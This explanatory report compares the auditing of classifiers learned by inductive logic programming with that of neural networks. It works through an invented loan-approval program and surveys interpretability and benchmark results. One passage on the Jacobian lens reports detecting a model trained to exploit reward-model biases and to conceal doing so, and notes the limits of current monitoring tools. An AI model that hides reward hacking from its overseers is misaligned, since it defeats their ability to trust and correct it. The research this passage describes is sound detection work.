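# Auditing classifiers learned by inductive logic programming, compared with black-box learners

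## How inductive logic programming learns a classifier

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces a logic program, which is a set of if-then rules that a computer can run and a person can read. Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, date the field to a 1991 paper by Stephen Muggleton, though work on generalising from examples in formal logic is at least twenty years older. Drug design was an early use. In 1992, King and colleagues gave pairs of drugs, along with facts about their chemical structure, to an ILP system called Golem, which produced rules for telling which drug in a pair is more active.

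Many learned programs are classifiers, which sort cases into classes, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals. An auditor has to find out what a classifier's decisions depend on and whether it ever decides in ways it shouldn't. That seems easier with a page of rules than with a neural network. It still helps to know how the search that produced the rules works, because somebody chose its examples, vocabulary and limits.

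### Facts, rules and entailment

Cropper and Dumančić introduce the notation with the toy problem of predicting whether a person is happy, using data on four people.

| Person | Job | Enjoys lego | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| alice | lego builder | yes | yes |
| bob | lego builder | no | no |
| claire | estate agent | yes | no |
| dave | estate agent | no | no |

ILP represents this data as atoms. An atom is a predicate (the name of a property or relation) applied to one or more arguments, as in `enjoys_lego(alice)` or `lego_builder(bob)`. A predicate with two arguments names a relation between things, as in `parent(ann,tom)`. Lower-case arguments stand for particular things, and capital letters are variables. A fact is an atom with no variables that is unconditionally true in the program.

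A rule looks like this:

```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The part before `:-` is the head and the part after it is the body. `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule means that anyone is happy if they are a lego builder and enjoy lego. The order of the conditions doesn't affect the meaning. If a program has several rules with the same head, each is a separate way to make the head true. A variable that appears only in the body means "there is some". For example, the rule `grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B)` makes A a grandparent of B if there is some C who is A's child and B's parent.

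A set of facts and rules entails an atom if the atom must be true whenever everything in the set is true. When alice replaces A in the lego rule, both conditions are facts in the data, so `happy(alice)` follows. When bob replaces A, the condition `enjoys_lego(bob)` is not among the facts and no rule yields it. ILP usually makes the closed-world assumption, under which anything the program can't prove counts as false, so bob is classified as not happy, and the data doesn't have to list everything bob doesn't enjoy. A rule fires for an example, or covers it, when the rule's conditions hold for that example, and the rule's coverage is the set of examples it covers.

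### The learning task

The learner starts from three sets. The background knowledge B holds the facts and rules that the user supplies, which here are six facts about jobs and lego. The positive examples E+ are the atoms that should come out true, here only `happy(alice)`. The negative examples E− are the atoms that should not: `happy(bob)`, `happy(claire)` and `happy(dave)`. The task is to find a set of rules H, called the hypothesis, such that

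```
B ∪ H ⊨ e   for every e in E+
B ∪ H ⊭ e   for every e in E−
```

where ⊨ stands for "entails". A hypothesis that entails all the positive examples is complete, and one that entails no negative example is consistent. The hypothesis that the system finally returns is the learned program, and together with the background knowledge it forms the classifier.

With the three predicates in the lego data and at most two conditions per rule, there are six rules to consider. The rule that requires only being a lego builder wrongly covers bob, and the rule that requires only enjoying lego wrongly covers claire. Every rule that requires being an estate agent misses alice. Only the rule with both lego conditions is complete and consistent, but those terms describe only how a rule fits the training examples. Here the examples are four people, only one of them happy, so a perfect fit doesn't show whether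 the rule would hold for a fifth.

Background knowledge resembles the features used in ordinary machine learning, but it can contain rules as well as facts. If the user supplies `polygon(A) :- rectangle(A)`, a learned rule may use `polygon` as a condition even though no fact in the data mentions polygons. Part of a learned rule's meaning may therefore depend on definitions that a person wrote beforehand.

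Real data contains mislabelled examples, so there may be no good program that is both complete and consistent. Most systems therefore relax the task and look for a program that entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. They differ in how they score this. Aleph, an older and still popular ILP system, by default scores a rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. A rule that covers 200 positives and 5 negatives scores 195, so it beats a rule that covers 150 positives and no negatives. A learned rule can therefore misclassify some of the examples it was learned from, and the system selects it with those errors already counted in its score. Other systems also penalise longer programs. Errors in the background knowledge are harder to deal with, because most systems assume that every background fact is true. Cropper and Dumančić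 regard this as a major limitation.

### Popper's search for a program

Six candidates are easy to try out one after another, but realistic tasks have far more. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, give a formula for the largest possible number of rules:

```
r = h · v^a · [ C(b·v^a, 1) + C(b·v^a, 2) + … + C(b·v^a, m) ]
```

Here h and b are the numbers of predicates that may appear in heads and in bodies, v is the number of variables allowed in a rule, a is the largest number of arguments that a predicate takes, m is the largest number of conditions in a body, and C(x, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from x. The lego task has h = 1, b = 3, v = 1, a = 1 and m = 2, so r = 3 + 3 = 6. With thirty predicates and up to four conditions, r is 31,930. A program is a set of rules, so allowing up to three rules gives more than five trillion possible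 programs.

Cropper and Morel developed a system called Popper, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a theory can be refuted but not proved. The system repeats three stages. In the generate stage, a constraint solver produces a program that satisfies every constraint gathered so far. In the test stage, Popper runs this program on the examples in Prolog, the standard logic programming language. If the program fails, Popper enters the constrain stage, where it uses the failure to create new constraints that rule out other programs that would have to fail for the same reason.

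Changes to a program have predictable effects on which cases it covers. Adding a condition to a rule produces a specialisation of the program, which covers the same cases or fewer. Removing a condition or adding another rule produces a generalisation, which covers the same cases or more. So if a program misses a positive example, all its specialisations will miss it too, and if it covers a negative example, all its generalisations will cover it too.

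Cropper and Morel illustrate the loop by learning `last(A,B)`, which should hold when B is the last element of the list A. The background knowledge has predicates for the first element of a list (`head`), the list without its first element (`tail`), the list backwards (`reverse`) and the empty list. The positive examples are that "laura" ends in a and "penelope" in e. The negative examples are that "emma" ends in m and "james" in e. For simplicity, they consider only eight candidate programs.

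Popper begins with `last(A,B) :- head(A,B)`, which returns the first letter. This gives l for laura and p for penelope, so the program misses both positive examples and is too specific. Popper therefore discards two other candidates, which add conditions to the same rule, without testing them.

The next candidate, `last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B)`, picks out the second letter. It gets laura and penelope right because each name's second letter is the same as its last. But it also gives m for emma, which is a negative example, so the rule is too general. This also rules out two other candidates that combine this rule with another one.

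Then Popper tries `last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), head(C,B)`, which reverses the list and takes the first letter. This rule passes on all four names, so Popper returns it. Popper tested three of the eight candidates, ruled out four without testing them, and did not reach the remaining one.

Without the example about emma, the second-letter program would have passed every test, and Popper would have returned it instead. That program would have been short and readable but wrong about most names.

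Popper compares the text of programs to decide which are specialisations or generalisations of a failed one. It checks whether the variables in one rule can be replaced so that the rule becomes part of the other (theta-subsumption). Cropper and Morel prove that this pruning never discards a program that solves the task. Popper applies a stronger constraint when a program covers no positive examples. This constraint can discard correct programs but, leaving aside programs whose rules call one another, never the smallest correct one.

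Popper tests programs in order of size, counting heads and conditions together. It moves to a larger size only when no candidates of the current size remain, so the program it returns is as small as any that fits the examples. Part of the reason for this order, according to *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021), is that Popper can rule out more candidates when a small program fails. If several programs of the same size fit equally well, Popper returns whichever one the solver produced first. The 2020 version of Popper needed correctly labelled examples, but Cropper and Dumančić's later comparison lists Popper among the systems that can handle noise.

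Aleph, by contrast, builds a program one rule at a time. It picks a positive example that no rule covers yet and constructs the most specific rule that covers it. For alice, this is the rule with both lego conditions. Aleph then tries more general versions, starting from the rule with no conditions, under which everyone is happy. That rule scores 1 − 3 = −2, each lego condition alone scores 0, and the two together score 1, so Aleph ends up with the same rule as before. It adds the best-scoring rule to the program, sets aside the positive examples it covers, and starts again with another. This is efficient, but because Aleph never compares whole programs, it can't guarantee the smallest one. It also has many settings that affect the result, and Cropper and Dumančić say that even experts find it hard to choose them well.

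### Language bias and invented predicates

Both systems search only the programs allowed by a language bias, which the user sets to limit the predicates, argument types and rule lengths in learned rules. In Popper, the basic language bias consists of two lists, one of the predicates allowed in rule heads and one of those allowed in rule bodies. A predicate on neither list can't appear in a learned rule, even if it would fit the examples well.

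Aleph uses mode declarations. For example, `modeb(2, parent(+person,-person))` lets `parent` appear in a rule body up to twice, because a person has at most two parents. The plus sign marks an argument that must already occur in the rule, and the minus sign marks one that may be new. A `#` marks a place for a constant, so a rule can include a particular number or category.

If the user chooses too weak a bias, the search may never finish, but too strong a bias may exclude the right program from the search space. Cropper and Dumančić count this trade-off among the main reasons ILP isn't more widely used.

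A strong bias can determine most of the output's form. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) used Popper to learn how family relations combine, in order to check language models' reasoning steps. They allowed only facts of the form `compose(r1,r2,r3)`, so Popper could return only a lookup table. They then compared this table with a reference table and filled in any missing entries by hand or by script, so the table they deployed was not purely learned.

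Some systems can also extend the vocabulary themselves. An invented predicate is an auxiliary predicate that the learner creates and defines, and that appears in neither the examples nor the background knowledge. Suppose the task is to learn `grandparent` and the user has supplied only `mother` and `father`. Without invention the learner needs four rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. With invention it can return this:

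```
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
```

The program shrinks from twelve atoms to seven and has the same consequences for grandparents. The learner's name for the new predicate, `inv`, is arbitrary, but a person who reads the two rules that define it will see that it means "parent" and can rename it. *Inductive logic programming at 30*, a review by Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), reports that most ILP systems, including Aleph, can't invent predicates. Some others can do it only if the user specifies the number and types of the new predicate's arguments in advance.

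### What a neural classifier stores

A neural network trained on the same four people would store numbers instead of rules. Suppose each person is described by two inputs, one for being a lego builder and one for enjoying lego, each set to 1 if true and 0 if not. A network with a single unit could multiply each input by 1, add the results, subtract 1.5, and predict "happy" if the total is above zero. Alice gets 0.5, bob and claire get −0.5 and dave gets −1.5, so all four predictions are right. The network stores only the numbers 1, 1 and −1.5. These numbers are called weights, and training adjusts them little by little until the errors on the examples are small. A larger network passes its inputs through layers of hidden features, each computed from a weighted sum of the features in the layer before. It may have millions or billions of weights, but it is still what Cropper and Dumančić call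 a table of numbers.

### The loan program

The following classifier, which decides on loan applications, is the running example. The classifier, the lender and the city are invented.

```
% learned rules
approve(A) :- income(A,high), good_record(A).
approve(A) :- guarantor(A,B), income(B,high), settled(A).

% background knowledge
settled(A) :- lives_in(A,D), established(D).
established(d1).
established(d2).
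established(d3).
established(d4).
```

A is the applicant, B is a person who has agreed to guarantee the loan, and D is one of the city's ten districts, d1 to d10. Under the upper learned rule, the lender approves applicants who have a high income and a good credit record. Under the lower one, it approves settled applicants who have a guarantor with a high income. An applicant is settled if they live in one of the established districts, d1 to d4.

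The learner produced only the two rules for `approve`. The developer wrote the definition of `settled` and the list of established districts and supplied both as background knowledge, so `settled` is not an invented predicate in the sense above. The remaining facts, about incomes, credit records, guarantors and addresses, come with each application. The program has no rule for refusal. It refuses an applicant under the closed-world assumption when neither `approve` rule covers them.

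## Why learned rules are considered easier to inspect than a neural network

The usual argument for preferring the loan program to a neural network has four premises: its rules are in a language that people can read, its symbols had meanings before the learning began, every approval has a proof that is the computation that led to it, and a person can check or change one part of the program without touching the rest. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) give a shorter version in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, which is that people can inspect ILP's hypotheses because they are symbolic. All four premises are roughly true of the loan program, but each can fail for a longer or messier program.

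### Testing the premises

After a few minutes learning the notation, anyone can work out a loan decision with pencil and paper. This is easy partly because there are only two `approve` rules. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that rule-based systems aren't inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The network for the lego data stores only three numbers, and a person could work out its output in much less time than it takes to read two thousand rules. Lipton also separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. In a logic program, that work depends on the decision. With two thousand rules, an approval may need just one rule to succeed, but a refusal is correct only if every rule fails.

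Fixed meanings give learned rules a real advantage over a network, whose weights mean nothing until training gives them a role. The lender knew what `guarantor(A,B)` meant before the learner ran, and learning can't change it. But the computer uses only the definitions, so the program would make the same decisions if the developer replaced `settled` with `p17` everywhere. A name is a comment by the developer, and it can mislead like any other comment. In the loan program, a settled applicant is someone who lives in districts d1 to d4, even if they moved in yesterday, but most people would guess that it means someone who has lived at the same address for years. Base features have a similar problem, because a fact such as `good_record(A)` arrives with each application and nothing in the program shows how anyone decided it.

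The premise about proofs is easiest to see with an applicant. Suppose maya lives in d2, and her guarantor omar has a high income. The program approves her in two steps:

```
lives_in(maya,d2), established(d2)
    → settled(maya)
guarantor(maya,omar), income(omar,high), settled(maya)
    → approve(maya)
```

These steps are a faithful explanation because the stated reasons are part of the computation that produced the decision. An auditor doesn't need to check them against a separate underlying process. However, a proof gives a sufficient reason, which is not always the only one. If maya also has a high income and a good record, the other `approve` rule covers her as well, and she would get the loan without omar. A refusal has no such proof, so an auditor has to explain it by finding a condition that fails in each rule.

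*Inductive Logic Programming*, an early introduction to the field, points out that a logic program's meaning stays very close to its text, so changing one part has predictable effects. If the lender deletes an `approve` rule, the program may approve fewer people but never more. But rules affect each other through the definitions they share. Adding the fact `established(d5)` changes neither `approve` rule, yet it allows people in d5 with well-paid guarantors to get loans.

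Things get more complicated once rules contain `not`, which holds when an attempted proof fails. Suppose the lender adds a scheme for newcomers:

```
approve(A) :- employed(A), not settled(A).
```

The new rule approves an employed person in d5 who has no guarantor and no high income. If someone then adds the fact `established(d5)`, this person becomes settled, the newcomer rule stops firing, and the program refuses them. A reader who looked only at the added fact would probably miss that it removes an approval.

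### Three senses of transparency

Lipton's main complaint is that researchers call models interpretable without fixing what they mean. He distinguishes three senses of transparency:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the model and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
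- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution even on new data.

If every predicate in the loan program were renamed `p1`, `p2` and so on, the program would still be simulatable but no longer decomposable, because Lipton requires the inputs themselves to be meaningful. The small lego network is also simulatable, and its weights look easy to explain because its two inputs are ordinary facts about people. Lipton warns that such explanations are fragile. In a linear model, for example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age or weak immunity.

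The inductive logic programming system Popper has a relatively transparent learning algorithm, because there is a proof that its pruning never removes an optimal solution. Lipton says that nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning will work on a new problem.

Later writers changed what these terms mean. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is wrong under Lipton's definitions, as the renamed loan program shows. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) use "algorithmic transparency" for the path from an input to an output rather than for the learning procedure. An auditor who reads that a model is algorithmically transparent therefore has to check which meaning the writer intends.

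### The comparison by Leech, Schoots and Skalse

Leech, Schoots and Skalse compared ILP with deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (2020). They count a system as safe when people have specified its goals correctly, it acts robustly on those goals, and people can be sure of both. The paper, presented at the SafeAI workshop in February 2021, is a survey with some formal definitions, so its conclusions depend on other people's results and on argument.

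ILP's background knowledge helps with specification. A user can write a requirement in first-order logic (logic with variables and "for all") and add it to the background knowledge B. For example, the lender could require that nobody who is bankrupt gets a loan. Leech and colleagues call a learned program M weakly consistent if B and M together entail no contradiction, and strongly consistent if this remains true after adding the positive examples. In deep learning, most methods for imposing requirements only penalise violations during training, because strict constraints are impractical to compute for networks with millions of parameters.

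Probabilistic versions of ILP can violate even weak consistency, and learners that tolerate noise are influenced by requirements given as examples but may not satisfy them. An incomplete search may also miss a program that meets the requirement. Many requirements are also hard to write in logic. Leech and colleagues doubt that anyone could encode human values completely, because people disagree about them and they depend on context.

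One test of robustness to input change is whether similar training sets lead to similar programs. Two training sets are similar if mostly the same hypotheses fit both, with the hypotheses weighted by complexity. Two programs are similar if they probably agree on a randomly sampled case. ILP copes well with changes of form, such as renaming a predicate or repeating an example, though the order of the examples can affect which fitting program the learner finds first. The claim about repetition seems to apply to learners that require a perfect fit. Aleph's default score, by contrast, counts examples, so a repeated example could count twice.

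Changing the meaning of a single example by negating it can completely change the output, as leaving out "emma" would have for Popper. Deep networks often ignore small changes but are vulnerable to adversarial ones, which someone has chosen to cause an error.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions a learner uses to generalise beyond its examples. An ILP user controls many of these assumptions through the language bias and the scoring of candidate rules. With networks, people choose the architecture but poorly understand why training favours some solutions over others. ILP's stronger bias also helps it learn from small datasets. Leech and colleagues concede that heavily customising the bias starts to look like writing the solution by hand, which takes expert labour.

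They also consider verification, which means checking that a model satisfies a requirement. For a learned program, a computer can add the negation of the requirement and try to derive a contradiction. Verification can be hard in the worst case for both kinds of model, but they judge that it is often easy in practice for programs learned by ILP. The network verifiers they found could handle thousands of nodes with exact methods, or around 100,000 with methods that sometimes fail to reach an answer. Learned programs are also easier to edit, because a user can add or remove rules without running the learner again, whereas further training gives little control over how a network changes.

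Learned programs are considered decomposable, even when an invented predicate is counter-intuitive, and a small study of sixteen people is cited as evidence that they are simulatable. The learning process is also easier to follow than a neural network's because a person can state what each step does, such as dropping a condition from a rule, although following thousands of these steps would be impractical.

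Leech and colleagues concede that ILP lags far behind neural networks on almost all tasks, including ones in chemistry and protein structure where it once did well. They suggest that this gap may understate ILP's potential, because they counted only about 130 ILP researchers worldwide, compared with roughly 420 at one deep learning laboratory. A deeper problem is that ILP needs data that is already symbolic. Rules may never capture many human concepts well, because these concepts seem to depend on continuous features and on similarity to known examples.

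Combining ILP with neural networks might help, and Zhang and colleagues describe a differentiable form of ILP that copes better with noise. But Leech and colleagues found that such hybrids tend to lose the safety properties that made ILP attractive. For example, if a network decided from raw bank statements whether `good_record(A)` holds, the `approve` rule would be as readable as before, but the most important part of the decision would happen inside the network. Leech and colleagues propose instead that ILP could learn requirements from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. People would check and edit these requirements before passing them to another learner.

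This 2021 assessment is more dated on networks than on logic programs. Leech and colleagues describe explainability for deep learning as a large field of post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training. Researchers can now also find and alter some of the concepts that a network uses while it runs.

### Explaining a network after training

Lipton discusses several kinds of post-hoc explanation, which can be useful without describing how the model works. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output, but it describes only one input, and moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. Another kind uses a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the black box only around the decision being explained. Some systems list the training examples that the network represents most similarly to the input, much as a doctor might cite earlier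 patients. Others train a second model on people's explanations so that it can write its own.

This last kind shows the danger most clearly, because training rewards the second model for sounding like a person explaining a decision, even when its explanation is wrong. Lipton compares this with university admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when these words disguised racial or gender discrimination. A surrogate can mislead less obviously, since it might agree with the network on every case near maya's and still use a different feature that correlates with the one the network uses.

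Lipton doesn't reject post-hoc explanations. He points out that people are interpretable only in this sense, since nobody can read the brain process behind someone's decision. An opaque model with a post-hoc explanation may also predict better than a transparent one. But an auditor needs separate evidence that such an explanation is faithful to the model, which isn't necessary for a proof from the loan program.

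### What researchers can read inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. According to the survey, it isn't clear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that matter most.

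One of the more striking recent results comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. The lens estimates which tokens an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text:

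```
J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t   over prompts and positions t' ≥ t
lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ) )
```

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and the derivative measures how a small change to it affects the final layer at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average this derivative over a thousand prompts to get the matrix J_ℓ. They multiply an activation by J_ℓ, rescale the result (`norm`), and use the model's output matrix W_U to turn it into a score for every token. `softmax` converts the scores to proportions. The result is a ranked list of words that a person can read.

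Finding a word in the readout doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports interventions. In one example, Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the readout, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is good evidence that the pattern is part of the computation, and it shows somewhat more control over a network than Leech and colleagues described.

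The lens can also find things that a developer has hidden. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and to conceal that it did so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's readouts even for unrelated questions, but never in those of a comparison model without the hidden goal.

Still, a readout gives an auditor much less information than a rule. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and some readouts make no sense. A readout also lists concepts without the relations between them. If a readout for a loan decision contained "guarantor", "income" and "high", an auditor couldn't tell whose income was high. In the loan program, the variable B in `guarantor(A,B), income(B,high)` shows whose income it is.

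Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, other methods train a replacement network to imitate part of the model using features that are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the labels still apply when the input is reworded. They measured the overlap between the twenty strongest features before and after, where 1 means the same features and 0 means none in common. For one type of replacement network on GPT-2, an old and small language model, swapping one word for a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, and rephrasing the sentence reduced it to 0.05. Most newer models did better, but their features still changed a lot.

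Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the synonym swaps. Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how far a replacement can differ from the original, but only for one layer at a time. With special training, they tightened this limit by about 90% in one GPT-2 layer. Even then, only two or three of the twenty features were guaranteed to survive rewording.

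Claims about narrow tasks are better supported. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports tests on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The researchers registered claims in advance about how few attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) are enough for a task, such as recalling a country's capital. They then certified 220 of the 223 claims by intervening on the running models, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. But as with maya's proof, showing that something is enough doesn't show that the model uses nothing else. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) likewise warns that explaining a task by a few components can mislead when researchers skip basic validity checks.

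It is harder to show that a large network doesn't use some piece of information. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that their lens is sufficient for monitoring, partly because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the representations it reads. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) responds to their paper at Anthropic's invitation. One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated the paper's core claims on another company's model. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses but also to produce misses and false alarms, and says that basically no existing technique reliably flags everything important.

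Formal proofs could in principle close this gap, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to find parts of a network with guaranteed behaviour. However, the verifiers it relies on remain limited for state-of-the-art models. For the loan program, a text search is enough to show that no rule or definition mentions age, so age can't affect a decision unless it has already been used to determine a base feature such as `good_record`.

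## When a logic program can replace a black box

Readable rules may lead a lender to more wrong decisions than a black box would, and how many more depends mostly on the data. ILP has the clearest advantage when a decision depends on how several things are related. The lower `approve` rule, for example, uses the guarantor's income instead of the applicant's. An ordinary learner works from a table with one row per applicant, so it can find this pattern only if someone has added a column for the guarantor's income. If guarantors can have guarantors of their own, no fixed number of columns is enough.

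Many rule learners, called propositional learners, also work from a single table and combine its columns with "and", "or" and "not". A propositional learner could learn the upper `approve` rule, which mentions only the applicant, but not the lower one. Most recent comparisons between rules and black boxes test propositional learners, so they provide only indirect evidence about ILP.

Relational data also helps only if someone can supply the background knowledge. Chemists already describe molecules as atoms joined by bonds, which translate directly into facts, but nobody has a similar description of a photograph. Continuous inputs are also difficult, because someone has to choose the threshold at which an income counts as `high`. The search must also finish, which becomes less likely as the number of examples and predicates grows.

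### ILP on payments and molecules

Wolfson and Acar ran into most of these difficulties in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Fraud Detection* (2024). They used differentiable ILP, which gives candidate rules weights and trains those weights gradually, as in a neural network. Their data, from the mobile payment simulator PaySim, contained 6.3 million transactions, about 8,200 of them fraudulent.

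The full training data needed too much memory, so they trained the system on samples of 200 or 1,010 transactions. It also accepts only true-or-false inputs, so they cut the numerical columns at thresholds that other learners had found. The best rule it learned was short:

```
is_fraud(X) :- transfer(X), external_dest(X).
```

For every 1,000 fraudulent transactions in the test data, this rule catches about 501 and raises about 14 false alarms. A decision tree catches 665 with 20 false alarms. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, catches 806 with 111 false alarms. However, Wolfson and Acar took the XGBoost result from earlier work that may have used different test data.

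Researchers often summarise such results with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are fraud) and recall (the share of frauds that get flagged). The rule scores 0.662, the tree 0.789 and XGBoost 0.841. Plain accuracy would be useless here, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.87% of the time.

In one run, the system learned this rule from a sample with only ten frauds. But the rule is propositional, so the experiment didn't test what ILP does best, which is learning relations. Wolfson and Acar tested that separately, on small invented datasets. From 36 facts and 26 examples, the system learned that X and Y belong to a chain of fraud if X received a fraudulent payment and then sent money to Y. A decision tree can't express this rule. However, learning it took about 23 minutes on a supercomputer, and Wolfson and Acar conclude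 that the method isn't ready for real use.

Molecules suit ILP much better. Flügel and Mossakowski (2026), in *HyDI*, combined Popper with a neural network to sort 51,670 molecules into the classes of ChEBI, a hierarchy of chemical compounds. They used 1,808 classes, including 825 leaf classes, which are the most specific ones. For each leaf class, Popper received up to 200 members and up to 200 non-members, and had sixty seconds to find a program with at most two rules. It looked for the program with the lowest cost:

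```
cost = size + α · (members missed) + β · (non-members included)
```

When the error weights α and β are both 1, another condition is worth adding only if it removes more than one error, so Popper is unlikely to add one just to fit a single mislabelled molecule. Flügel and Mossakowski also ran Popper with α = 3 and with β = 3. A lender could use these weights to penalize approving a bad loan more than refusing a good one.

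They then compared the resulting programs with the network on validation molecules and kept whichever had the best F1 score, with ties going to the programs. Programs replaced the network for 314 leaf classes (38%). This is the best recent evidence in this report that ILP proper can compete with a neural network, but the selection somewhat favoured the programs because up to three of them were compared with one network. Ties are also likely in small classes, since some have as few as 25 molecules and their validation data may contain only two or three members.

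The rules also don't replace the network completely, even for those 314 classes. With its predicates renamed, the rule for pyrazoles is:

```
pyrazole(M) :- has_atom(M,A), aromatic_bond(A,B),
               nitrogen(A), nitrogen(B).
```

This rule works only for molecules already known to be diazoles, the class above pyrazoles. Without that condition, the rule would also cover pyridazine, which has two neighbouring nitrogen atoms but a larger ring. The network decides whether a molecule is a diazole, and HyDI's printed explanation marks this condition as "not verified".

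Flügel and Mossakowski kept the network for the higher classes partly because errors accumulate. If a molecule had to pass ten classifiers in a row, each recognising 95% of true members with independent errors, only about 60% (0.95^10) of the true members would reach the bottom.

### Rule learners on ordinary tables

Propositional learners have had more direct tests against black boxes. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained networks whose units compute "and" and "or". After training, they rounded each connection to 1, −1 or 0, meaning that a feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. This turned the network into a set of if-then rules. They compared these rules with XGBoost using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

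| Dataset | F1 of the rules (%) | F1 of XGBoost (%) | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 99.91 | 8.0 |
| Chess endgame | 99.31 | 99.34 | 9.2 |
| Kidney disease | 98.08 | 99.03 | 6.8 |
| Wine | 94.44 | 98.22 | 29.4 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.22 | 87.85 | 18.6 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 65.38 | 70.47 | 69.2 |
| Balance scale, as numbers | 57.54 | 66.86 | 94.2 |
| Balance scale, as categories | 53.75 | 66.86 | 71.8 |

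The rules match XGBoost on the two board games and come close on kidney disease, with fewer than ten rules each time. On tic-tac-toe they are exactly the eight ways to get three in a row. On the census data, the rules score five points lower than XGBoost, and there are 69 of them, each with an average of more than 22 feature values or thresholds. So the lender would lose accuracy and still not get a program that anyone could easily read.

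The balance scale shows why some problems don't suit rules. The scale tips towards the side where weight times distance is greater. That is one line of arithmetic, but a learner that can only combine separate values has to list the 625 combinations.

Adding rules can restore some accuracy. A competing system, the Rule-based Representation Learner, had an F1 score of 80.31 on the census data with an average of 2,855 rules. This is ten points above XGBoost, a surprising gap that may arise because the two F1 scores are averaged over the classes differently. The same system scored 95.26 on Monk's second problem without recovering any of the fifteen known true rules. Perreault and colleagues' networks scored only 79.22 but recovered about half of them. An accurate rule set can therefore mislead a reader about how the data were generated, even though it correctly describes the classifier.

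Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, trained a single model on random logical formulas. The model can produce propositional rules for a new dataset without further training. On fourteen standard datasets, its rules averaged 69.7% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for XGBoost and 75.5% for RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995. However, Phua trained XGBoost and RIPPER separately on each dataset.

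The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. RIPPER got only 20.6% on a hepatitis dataset where XGBoost got 79.4%. Without that dataset, the gap between their averages shrinks from about seven points to about three. RIPPER was slightly better than XGBoost on one credit dataset (83.1% against 82.1%) and much worse on another, German credit (58.3% against 66.9%). The best score by any of the nine learners on German credit was exactly 70.0% in every fold, which is what a lender would get by treating every applicant as a good risk.

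This is partly because Phua trained the learners on only about a fifth of each dataset and split continuous features at the median. Tic-tac-toe has no continuous features, yet XGBoost still classified only 69.4% of boards correctly. When Perreault and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the boards, its F1 score was nearly perfect. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but that can't explain such a large gap. A lender with so few examples shouldn't assume that a black box will be accurate either.

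Label noise changes the ranking again. When Phua's test data had no wrong labels, a decision tree got 100%, RIPPER 98.4% and the pretrained model 92.3%. With 30% of the labels flipped, the tree and RIPPER fell to about 70%, while the pretrained model still got 87.4%. The pretrained model chooses features by their overall statistics, so individual wrong labels affect it less. These results are a reason to check how a rule learner handles errors before trusting its rules, though they don't show that ILP handles noise badly, since neither the tree nor RIPPER is an ILP system.

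The FOLD family of learners falls between these methods and ILP. They output logic programs that can contain exceptions, but they learn from ordinary tables. *FOLD-RM* (2022) reports accuracy similar to that of XGBoost and a neural network. In *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification*, Murthy, Sebastian and colleagues (2025) report that a newer version, FOLD-SE, equalled or beat XGBoost on all seven datasets they tried. It scored 100% on five of them, including a glass-type dataset on which XGBoost scored 72%.

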